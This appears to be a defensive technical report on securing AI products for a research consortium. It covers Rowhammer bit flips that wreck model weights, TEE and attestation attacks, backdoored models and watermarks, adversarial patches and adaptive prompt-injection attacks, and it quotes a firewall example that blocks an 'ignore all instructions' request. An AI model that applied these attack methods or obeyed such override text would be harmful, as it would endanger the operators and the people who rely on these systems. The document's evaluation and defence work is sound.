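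In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) made the Rowhammer attack work on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000, for the first time. They flipped only eight bits in the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip could cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a well-known image classifier, from 80.3 percent to under 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among its 1,000 categories. Four other classifiers had similar drops in accuracy.

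One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store weights. Each weight took up 16 bits, and a few of those set its scale, like the exponent in scientific notation. Changing the most significant of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the rest of the calculation. Flipping bits that held a weight's digits hardly changed accuracy. The attacker therefore needs a little luck in which weight and which bit the fault hits. With a suitable flip, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy.

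The usual defence is *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits so it can repair one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6.5 percent of the memory. Nvidia recommended that customers switch it on.

That was enough for about a year. In 2026, three further attacks, called GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer, but error correction still stopped them. GDDRHammer caused the most flips of the three, 758 per gigabyte on an A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused more than 114,000 per gigabyte on the same type of card. With so many flips, some blocks contained two or three wrong bits, which is more than the memory can repair. Even with error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour,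 and the researchers also gained full control of the system.

In all these attacks, the attacker could already run programs on the victim's graphics card, as customers who share a card in a data centre can. A data centre may therefore be more exposed than a factory. A cutting machine has no reason to run strangers' programs, and blocking them protects it better than any type of memory. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, and GPUThor's targets were all workstation cards, so neither result shows how the smaller chips in SHASAI's products would behave. Error correction is still worth using in a machine with a blade, because memory errors also happen by accident.

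### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it does | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Splits each secret number into random parts | Extra arithmetic, and usually a specially designed chip | Rarely possible on chips already on sale |
| Shielding | Weakens emissions with a metal cover | Money, weight and trapped heat | An attacker can remove it or measure the power supply |
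| Switching weights | Chooses at random between equally accurate versions of each layer | A larger and slower model | Some signal may remain |
| Error-correcting memory | Repairs single wrong bits | 3–10% of speed and 6.5% of memory on an A6000 | Several wrong bits in one block |
| Secure boot | Refuses to start altered software | A slower start, and years of looking after keys | Checks only at start-up |
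| Encrypted weights | Makes the stored file useless without a key | Safe storage for the key, and a delay in loading | The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them |
| Trusted execution environment | Shuts other software out of part of the processor | Some speed, and a suitable processor | Attackers with physical access |

*Masking* deals with the cause of the leak. To mask a weight of 5, the chip might pick the random number 12 and split the weight into 12 and −7. It multiplies the input by each part and adds the results, which gives the same answer as multiplying by 5. Because the parts change on every run, measuring either one reveals nothing about the weight. But the chip does at least twice as many multiplications, and Kurian and colleagues note that masking needs extensive hardware changes.

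Their own method works on Google's Edge TPU, a chip already on sale. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks among them at random each time it runs the model. Three versions of each of ten layers give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. In the best configuration, the signal fell below the usual detection threshold for most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point. However, the chip has to calculate every version of some layers and discard all but one of the results, so running time and model size grow in proportion to the number of versions. This overhead might be acceptable on a communication aid but not on a vehicle that has to brake in time.

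Secure boot begins with the root of trust, which holds a key that attackers should be unable to change. It uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of software. That software checks the next piece, and so on, until the last one checks the model. The manufacturer has to protect its signing key for as long as customers use the product, which for a factory machine could be 15 years. Secure boot also makes independent repairs harder, since the machine rejects a repair firm's software along with an attacker's. It cannot detect changes after start-up, such as a bit flipping in working memory, because the stored file and its signature are still correct.

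Encrypting the weights adds little overhead and stops a rival from simply copying the file. But once the chip decrypts them, they can leak through its emissions, just as unencrypted weights can. Kurian and colleagues cite an attack that accurately recovered a model from an AMD accelerator with built-in encryption.

For most small manufacturers, secure boot and encrypted storage are probably enough. Suppose a rival could photograph and label its own fish for 50,000 euros. A custom chip with masking would cost the manufacturer far more than that, and the rival would take its own photographs instead of copying the model. Stronger protection makes sense if the training data is very hard to replace, or if a copy of the model would help someone plan an attack that could injure people.

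### Trusted execution environments and physical access

A trusted execution environment is supposed to protect a program and its data even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer's software. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a summary of an attack on this technology, explains that server versions can cover an entire virtual machine or graphics processor. The technology therefore seems well suited to protecting a valuable model on a customer's premises.

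The attack dates from October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the traffic. The device cost less than 1,000 dollars, mostly for second-hand parts, while an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars.

The processor encrypts whatever it sends to this memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeats and gradually work out what they stand for. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both this attack and a similar one, Battering RAM, to this type of encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, chipmakers adopted it so that they could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

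The researchers extracted the key that a fully updated Intel server uses to sign its attestations, which let them sign false ones for a machine with no protection. They also ran AI programs unprotected while passing Nvidia's check, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. Intel has said that it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to prevent physical attacks.

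That may be a reasonable position for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, includes whoever hosts the hardware among the parties a user has to trust. With a cutting machine, the host is the customer, who may be trying to copy the model. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the technology now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors from an approved list of secure sites. Neither measure helps with a product that has to operate in a factory or on the road.

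A software attack can also break this protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. An attacker who can run code on an outdated version of the chip's security firmware can extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attacker can then forge reports for any firmware version, including the latest.

These attacks all target server processors. SHASAI's products will probably use smaller chips with different kinds of protected area, which may be more or less secure. The partners should therefore test the chip each product uses against an attacker who has the device on a workbench and about $1,000 to spend.

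### Encryption or a watermark

Encryption is meant to prevent copying, while a *watermark* helps the owner prove that it has happened. Suppose a model sorts fish into ten species. Its owner chooses ten abstract patterns, assigns each a species at random and trains the model to give those answers. If a competitor's model gives the same ten answers, it is probably a copy, because an unrelated model would have roughly a one in ten billion chance of matching them all.

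A watermark adds no computation while the model is running. Unlike encryption, it also works against an employee who has the decryption key. But the owner has to find the copy, get access to its answers and convince a court, by which time the competitor may have been selling it for years. A thief can also weaken the watermark by training the model further. If, instead of copying the model, the thief ran fish through the machine and trained a new model on the cuts or labels, that model may never have learned the secret answers.

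This kind of watermark is technically a backdoor, triggered by the abstract patterns. SHASAI promises both to detect backdoors and to protect intellectual property, and these goals could conflict. A good detector should flag a watermarked model, and retraining that removes a backdoor may also remove the watermark. The owner could tell the testers about the watermark in advance, but then more people would know the secret. The partners will have to resolve this conflict if they want developers to use their tools together.

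### Remote attestation step by step

The standard description of remote attestation is RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body for internet standards. In its terms, the device is the *attester*, the *verifier* checks the device's evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the result.

Suppose a delivery firm checks each vehicle before it leaves the depot:

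1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the vehicle a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** The vehicle provides hashes of its firmware, its other software and its model. It normally computes each hash as it loads that component, starting from the root of trust.
3. **Signature.** The vehicle signs the hashes and the random number with a private key that should never leave its protected hardware.
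4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
5. **Decision.** The delivery firm, as the relying party, lets the vehicle leave or keeps it in the depot.

The random number stops a tampered vehicle from replaying an answer it gave before the tampering. RFC 9334 separates the roles because a delivery firm is unlikely to know which hashes are correct. The vehicle's manufacturer can supply the correct hashes, and the chip's manufacturer can vouch for the signing key.

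Attestation can also control access to an encrypted model. *AI Attestation*, a page from Fortanix, which sells such services, describes a check that a device must pass before it receives any decryption keys. A thief who altered a stolen vehicle's software would then have the encrypted model but no key, unless the vehicle had already stored one.

Every update changes at least one hash, so the manufacturer must add the new hash to the list of approved values before sending the update out. Otherwise the whole fleet fails the check the next morning. This would be an expensive nuisance for a delivery firm, but a communication aid that did not start for the same reason would leave its user unable to speak. An aid that fails the check should therefore keep its basic functions running and report the problem.

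A valid attestation result can still be wrong if an attacker has extracted the signing key, as in TEE.fail, and can sign any hashes. It can also be out of date, because the device usually measures its software as it loads, and a bit that flips in memory later does not appear in the evidence. A developer can repeat the measurement while the device is running, but this takes processing time and still leaves gaps between checks.

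### An approved model with a backdoor

The backdoored fish-cutting machine would pass all five attestation steps. The random number would be fresh, the signature valid and the hash on the approved list, but a green clip would still make the machine ruin the fish. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", and the same is true of model weights.

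The mistake is in the list of approved values, so a better root of trust would not fix it. One way to improve the list is to require evidence about how the model behaves. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a system in which a device attests to properties that an audit has confirmed, without the developer having to disclose the program or model. For the cutting machine, an auditor could use a trusted execution environment to search the model for backdoors, then sign the result together with the model's hash. The fish processor would then know which tests the model had passed, and the machine's maker would not have to hand over the weights.

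Because of attacks like TEE.fail, *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host the audit hardware. That would suit SHASAI well, since an auditor can test the model in a guarded data centre even though the machine has to run it in a factory. But the signed result is reliable only if the search is. If the search misses the green clip, the auditor will sign a certificate for the backdoored model, and customers may trust that certificate more than they would have trusted the hash alone.

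Attestation becomes much more useful once someone has found the backdoor. The company can remove the model's hash from the approved list, and every machine still running that model will fail its next check. If there are 400 machines in 30 factories, the company can see which ones still need a new model without sending anyone to look. Attestation also helps with the investigation. If a machine attested correctly on the morning it ruined the fish, and its signing key is still secret, probably no one at the factory had swapped the model beforehand. The company can then investigate the training data, where this attack began.

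## Testing with simulated attacks and in three trials

Accuracy tests missed the backdoor in the fish-cutting model. They measure how a product performs in normal use, while attackers look for inputs that rarely occur there. SHASAI therefore promises a virtual platform with automated suites of attacks and defences, followed by trials on the three real products. The partners have published no design for the platform, but earlier research shows what a good one needs.

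### How a test platform works

Much of the work on such platforms concerns *evasion attacks*, in which the attacker takes an input x that the model gets right and looks for an altered version x′, within agreed limits, that the model gets wrong. For the delivery vehicle, x could be a camera image of a pedestrian, and x′ the same scene with a printed patch on the pedestrian's coat.

A test of the vehicle's pedestrian detector might go like this:

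1. The tester defines success, for example that the detector misses a person 10 metres away for a full second.
2. The tester decides what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels: the attacker has the whole model, sees the model's confidence in each possible answer, or sees only the final answer.
3. The tester sets limits, such as the size of the patch, the number of attempts and the computing time.
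4. A program proposes a patch, measures how far it lowers the detector's confidence, keeps the best version, alters it and tries again, perhaps thousands of times.
5. The tester tries the finished patch in new scenes. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this in a driving simulator by developing patches in one virtual town and testing them in another.
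6. The tester repeats the run without the patch, and with and without each defence.

Tests of SHASAI's products should simulate an attacker who has the whole model, because anyone who copies the weights from a cutting machine's storage can develop an attack on an ordinary computer.

Suites of simulated attacks already exist. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit with more than 50 attacks and 28 defences. The toolkit also checks for a common error in such tests, which is to judge a model robust when its defence only disrupts the gradients that the attack program follows and a different search method could still succeed. SHASAI could reuse a toolkit like this and focus on tests that most toolkits lack, such as one that jams the vehicle's control link while a patch hides a pedestrian.

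### Scoring an attack

Suppose the tester shows the detector 1,000 images with one pedestrian in each. It finds 950 of them without the patch. With the patch it finds 760, all of them among the original 950. There are several ways to report this:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Attack success rate | (950 − 760) / 950 | 20% |
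| Attack gain | 24% missed with the patch − 5% missed without it | 19 points |

*Accuracy under attack* is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and here it counts only pedestrians the detector would have found without the patch. Some researchers count every miss, which would give 24 percent here but include 50 people the detector misses even without the patch. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses attack gain to correct for this.

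When a system is tested against several attacks, the average success rate can understate the risk. Two patches might each hide 20 percent of pedestrians, but if they hide different people, an attacker who can choose the right patch for each person succeeds 40 percent of the time. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading image classifiers. That figure comes from one independent researcher's own toolkit, but the platform should still report the worst case as well as the average.

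### What a thousand failed attacks show

If each attack succeeds with probability q, then n independent attacks all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 1,000 attacks, this probability is 5 percent when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. A tester who sees 1,000 failures in a row can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate is at most about 0.3 percent. This bound is approximately 3/n.

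The bound applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Testing a thousand variations of one patch in one street provides no evidence about a different type of patch. Consecutive video frames are also far from independent samples.

Attackers also don't choose at random. Suppose one patch in 10,000 works every time. A tester who draws 1,000 patches at random will miss it about 90 percent of the time, but an attacker who finds it can print as many copies as they like.

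### What a certificate guarantees

A proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those that nobody has tried. One well-known method is *randomised smoothing*. The product makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. That answer comes with a *certified radius*:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

- R is the distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer. To measure the distance, square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
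- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).
- p is the probability that the model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. In practice, it is a cautious estimate from a sample, and it must be above 0.5.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 percent of the curve lies below that point.

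With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. If the attacker changes the image by a distance d, the winning answer's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This minimum is 74 percent at d = 0.32 and 50 percent at d = 0.64, where another answer could win.

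The guarantee holds within the radius even against an attacker who knows everything about the model, but the guaranteed answer may still be wrong. A radius of 0.64 is also very small. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, so this certificate wouldn't cover even a one-pixel sticker that made that change. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes too faint for people to notice, and that the method needs a lot of computing. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the image harder to recognise, so p falls.

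Other certificates do cover patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which can prove for some objects that no patch within stated limits will hide them without raising an alarm. It lowers normal performance by less than 1 percent. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested DetectorGuard and another certified defence against a patch that hides people. With one widely used detector, both scored about 69 out of 100 for detection, while the best defence without a proof scored 87.

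A proof also depends on the software that checks it. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

An automated suite mostly contains published attacks. Developers can tune a defence until it stops all of them, but an attacker who knows how the defence works can still design a new attack against it, called an *adaptive attack*.

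The clearest recent evidence comes from language models. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had let almost no attacks through in their original tests, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Against two of them, about 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95 percent of the adaptive attacks. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

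Other researchers found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. Adaptive attacks raised the average success rate from 21.7 to 41.8 percent on one language model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. In *AutoDojo* (2026), five defences for AI agents nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but four of them weakened when the attack adapted. Defences built into the system around the model were among those that still gave some protection, which fits the case for isolating a model instead of trying to make it resist every input.

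Image models have the same problem. One defence cleans each image before classifying it, and its developers reported 70.64 percent accuracy under attack. A later evaluation found 45.83 percent, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

The study by Zheng and colleagues is the most relevant to SHASAI's vehicle, because it covers patches that hide people from cameras. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. One defence, PAD, remained fairly robust, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. At 15 kilometres an hour, a delivery vehicle would travel 125 metres in that time.

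Most attackers will not have a research team or a large computing budget. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to test whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A small manufacturer might be satisfied with a defence that takes an expert two months to defeat, at least until someone publishes the method. SHASAI's platform should therefore report the time and knowledge each successful attack took, along with the success rate. The partners should also keep some attacks secret from the people who build the defences, and pay skilled testers to invent new ones.

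### From the simulator to the street

Printing alone can weaken an attack. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions cut it only to 0.90. Printing changed the colour of nearly every pixel.

Yuan and Zhang compared real and simulated patches much more closely. They stuck printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 305 positions on average. They then recreated these views in two ways. The simpler way was to tilt and scale a digital patch and paste it onto an image of the object. The other was to build a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs and embed the patch in it. The same image classifier judged all the pictures, with these attack success rates:

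| Camera position | Real photographs | Pasted patch | 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, angle under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, angle 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, angle under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| Over 3 m, angle under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The pasted patch's errors partly cancel out, which makes its average look tolerable. It greatly overstates the danger from close up at a sharp angle and understates it from straight ahead. The reconstruction is much more accurate than the pasted patch within three metres, but overstates the danger beyond that. It could suit the cutting machine, where the camera is probably fixed close to the food. The vehicle covers three metres in about 0.7 seconds at 15 kilometres an hour, so it has to detect pedestrians from further away, where the reconstruction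 is least accurate.

Complete products can also resist attacks that work on an AI model alone. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models on sale in the United States. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used three published methods to develop stickers on public AI models. They drove each car past the signs at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park, three times for each combination of car, sign and sticker.

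Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent against research models that the attackers had also not seen. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three trials. Three failures in three trials are weak evidence about any one combination, because its true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for a particular car.

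Wang and colleagues found a likely reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if the researchers removed it after a second and waited a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the car looks. If a car looks ten times and a sticker has an independent 50 percent chance of working each time, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. A fake sign with the same chance of working on each look has to succeed only once, and the probability of that over ten looks is 99.9 percent. Memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs more effective, and a test of the model alone would show neither effect.

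Mechanical parts can also compensate for some errors. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) found that attacks on robots were weaker in reality than in simulation, partly because the robot smoothed its movements, which offset some wrong decisions. A cutting machine may benefit less from this, because a single cut in the wrong place spoils the food.

Some attacks still work in the real world. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), printed patches kept high success rates in real street scenes. The robot patches also made every task fail in three physical demonstrations, wherever the researchers placed them.

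Defences that work well in one test don't always work well in another. PAD was among the best defences in digital tests, but when Zheng and colleagues photographed people with printed patches, several others did better because PAD tended to mistake the people for patches. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the driving model that best resisted a patch in one set of scenes was still highly vulnerable to direct changes to the digital image.

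SHASAI's virtual platform is therefore best suited to finding weaknesses cheaply and deciding which to test on the real product. A success rate from the simulator should not go into a risk assessment until someone has repeated at least some of the simulated attacks with a printed patch and the real camera.

### What three trials can show

The consortium claims in its CORDIS summary that the differences between the three cases "maximize the transferability of solutions". Different cases are better for this than similar ones because if the same tool works on a cutting machine, a communication aid and a vehicle, its success probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one product. One clear failure would also disprove a claim that the tool works on any AI system.

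Three cases can't show how often the tools would work elsewhere. Even if the partners had picked three products at random and a tool worked on all three, the share of products on which it works could still be as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the partners chose the products when they wrote the proposal, and they will have three years to adapt the tools to them.

The claim also depends on how many tools the partners try on each product, which the summary does not specify. If they test attestation only on the vehicle and the poisoning detector only on the cutting machine, the evidence for each tool will come from a single product.

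A risk assessment method or a program that reads bills of materials could work on all three products with few changes, but evasion tests are more specific to each product. The vehicle's camera films strangers in changing weather, while the cutting machine's camera probably films food under constant light. Many eye trackers use infrared cameras, which may not register the colours of a printed patch.

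The partners could test transferability directly by developing a tool on two of the products, then giving it unchanged to the engineers of the third. The hours those engineers need and the drop in the tool's performance would be far better evidence than the variety of the cases. Testing it on a fourth product, from a company outside the consortium, would be better still.

### What a convincing trial would report

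A trial needs a baseline, so Wang and colleagues first drove each car past clean signs. The cars recognised all of them, which meant that later failures to detect signs with stickers could be attributed to the stickers. SHASAI's partners should likewise run the same attacks on each product with and without the new tools. The version without them should still have ordinary protection, such as password controls and a safety circuit. Otherwise the partners may credit the tools with stopping attacks that a cheaper measure would also have stopped.

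People from outside the consortium should carry out at least some of the attacks. They should know how the defences work, have several weeks to prepare and earn a reward for each successful attack. The vehicle would need a closed track, like the one in Catalonia where another European project, SELFY, tested its vehicle security tools. Applus+ IDIADA's *Real-world trials in Catalonia showcase new cybersecurity tools* describes a layout with junctions, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. In one scenario, a hacked vehicle sent misleading information while the system had to detect a vulnerable road user. For the communication aid, the first attacks should involve testers who don't depend on the device.

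Physical runs are slow, so the report should give the number of attempts next to every percentage. A day on a track might allow 30 runs. If the attack fails in all 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10 percent.

The partners should count false alarms per day of normal work, because rates per image look misleadingly small. A machine that cuts 40 fillets a minute for 16 hours handles 38,400 a day. A tool that wrongly stops it for one fillet in a thousand would cause about 38 stoppages a day.

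The evaluation should count the engineers' time, any extra hardware and any delay. Even if a check takes only a fifth of a second, the vehicle travels another 80 centimetres at 15 kilometres an hour before it finishes.

The partners should publish the planned attacks and the criteria for success before each trial, then report every result, including attacks that succeeded and tools they couldn't get to work. Firms that hope to sell the tools have a reason to leave out such failures, but under the lump-sum rules, reporting a failed defence need not reduce their grant.

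## Monitoring and AI firewalls in operation

Testing will miss some attacks, and others will appear only after the product is sold. SHASAI's plan on CORDIS therefore includes monitoring and AI firewalls for systems in use, and Radboud University also mentions "automated threat response in real-world environments". The partners have not explained how any of this will work, but other researchers have measured how similar monitors perform.

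### What each monitor observes

*Anomaly detection* looks for departures from normal behaviour, in a machine usually by watching sensor values. *Intrusion detection* looks for signs of an attacker, here in network traffic. An *AI firewall* inspects a model's inputs and outputs. On the delivery vehicle, they might work like this:

| Monitor | Observes | Could notice | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
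| Anomaly detection | Sensor values | A speed reading of 15 km/h while the wheels stand still | A printed patch that hides a pedestrian, because every sensor works normally |
| Intrusion detection | Network traffic | Brake commands that arrive twice as often as usual | The same patch, because it sends no messages |
| AI firewall | The model's inputs and outputs | A part of the image with the odd texture of a printed patch | A false steering command that never passes through the model |

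Intrusion detection and anomaly detection overlap, because many intrusion detectors look for anomalies in traffic. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) distinguishes detectors that search for known attack patterns from those that model normal traffic and flag deviations. The first kind is of little use against new kinds of attack, which the second can catch, though it may also raise an alarm after a harmless software update.

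Most vehicles carry their internal messages on a Controller Area Network (CAN). CAN does not check who sent a message, so a hijacked component can send forged commands that other components may obey, as *CANMentor* (2026) explains.

A monitor can also watch how a model reaches its answer. *TRIM* (2026) reviews methods that use a perception model's confidence, its internal activity or disagreement between sensors. Confidence alone is a poor guide because a model can be confidently wrong, and if it misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection to give a low confidence score.

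### Filters for text and filters for images

Companies sell AI firewalls mainly for chatbots. Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, for example, blocks hostile prompts and filters harmful answers. FINOS's *AI Firewall Implementation and Management*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls the technology "emerging". In its example of a bank's chatbot, the firewall blocks a request to ignore all instructions and reveal the chief executive's contact details, and removes a full account number from an answer.

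Filters like this can be fairly fast. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes one for road-traffic systems. It completed all its checks within 118 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. Its classifier wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of harmless inputs and missed 2.0 percent of harmful ones.

A camera-based model needs a filter that recognises a hostile patch from patterns in the pixels rather than from suspicious words. A bank's customer can rephrase a blocked question, but a vehicle that discards a camera image has no camera view of the road at that moment, so the filter has to repair the image or hand over to another sensor.

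Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, built a filter that repairs images on small onboard computers. It works in three steps:

1. Cut the image into pieces about 50 pixels wide.
2. Measure how much the pixel values in each piece reveal about those in neighbouring pieces, and pick out the most unusual pieces. Hostile patches tend to have abnormally high values.
3. Simplify those pieces mathematically, which weakens the hostile pattern but keeps most of the picture.

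On a Jetson Orin Nano, a patch cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 78.6 to 3.1 percent, and the filter restored it to 66.0 percent. But the filter took 0.32 seconds per image, over four times as long as the classifier. For detecting people in larger images, it took 1.38 seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 kilometres an hour travels nearly 6 metres. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process images in small batches to keep the processors busy. This increases the number of images processed per second, but each filtered image is still delayed.

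Such delays can cause collisions. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of driving models with an artificial delay. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the models completed at least 91 percent of their routes, but at 200 milliseconds collision rates reached 83 to 100 percent. A slow vehicle with a human driver may tolerate more, but a filter that takes over a second is too slow for emergency braking. The cutting machine has more time, 1.5 seconds per fillet at 40 fillets a minute, so a filter that takes a third of a second might be fast enough.

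Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that located patches most accurately did not protect the object detector best. SHASAI's partners should therefore measure whether the vehicle still detects the pedestrian rather than how precisely the filter outlines the patch.

### How a detector learns what is normal

Many industrial detectors learn how a system should behave, compare this with what it does, and turn the difference into a score, according to *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026). They raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

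Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026), in *Deep Defence on Wheels*, trained a detector of this kind on normal CAN traffic. Their model, an *autoencoder*, compresses the identifiers of 100 messages and then reconstructs them. It makes more errors on unfamiliar sequences, so the number of errors can serve as the anomaly score. Because its input includes only the identifiers, it can miss a new attack that changes only the contents of messages.

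To set the threshold, the two researchers held back a tenth of the normal traffic and chose the lowest value that gave no false alarms on it. They used no attack data for this, so they didn't tune the threshold to particular attacks.

This data contained only 150 blocks of 100 messages for one car, a Chevrolet Spark. Even with no false alarms in 150 blocks, the true rate could be as high as about 2 percent at 95 percent confidence. A busy CAN network carries 2,000 messages, or 20 blocks, a second, so a 2 percent rate would mean 24 false alarms a minute. Khandelwal and Shreejith point out that testing on this data is not independent.

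Lowering a detection threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. A better model or an additional sensor can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, but a developer still has to choose a threshold.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a monitor checks one million inputs a day, of which ten are hostile. It detects 99 percent of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones:

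- Real alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about ten.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / 1,009.9, or about 1 percent.

Spending two minutes on each alarm would take nearly 34 hours a day. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the monitor still classifies 99.9 percent of all inputs correctly.

The next table shows how the threshold might change the result. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

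| Threshold | Hostile inputs detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| High | 80% | 0.001% | 8 | About 10 | 44% |

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces a million in just over nine hours. At the medium threshold, the monitor would raise a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. But ten hostile images could come from a third of a second of a single attack, which the monitor needs to detect only once. In that case, the high threshold would be the better choice.

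A developer could also require two suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm. This would cut 1,000 false alarms a day to about one if they were independent, but they cluster, because a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one image is usually still there in the next.

Waiting for more evidence also delays the response. The industrial detector in *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) waits for a sustained deviation before it raises an alarm. It gave few false alarms but took longer to respond, and on average it caught 57 percent of the attacks in each test file.

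### What recent studies measured

Khandelwal and Shreejith's second detector learned from labelled examples of known attacks and runs on the same chip as the autoencoder. In one test it wrongly flagged 7 of 502,591 normal messages and missed 4 of 117,609 attack messages. Each check took a quarter of a millisecond. These error rates are low, but at 2,000 normal messages a second the detector would still produce about 100 false alarms an hour.

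The test data makes the result less convincing. Koltai and colleagues point out that this widely used dataset combines attacks recorded in a stationary car with normal network traffic recorded while driving. A detector could therefore score well partly by distinguishing a stationary car from a moving one.

Koltai and her colleagues tested five other detectors on seven datasets. One scored 99.8 percent on one dataset but 50 percent on another, which is no better than chance. They also compared two cars under identical attacks using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. One detector scored 30 percent on an Opel Astra and 89 percent on a Renault Clio, probably because the cars' normal traffic differs. SHASAI's partners should therefore expect to retrain and retest a detector for each vehicle model.

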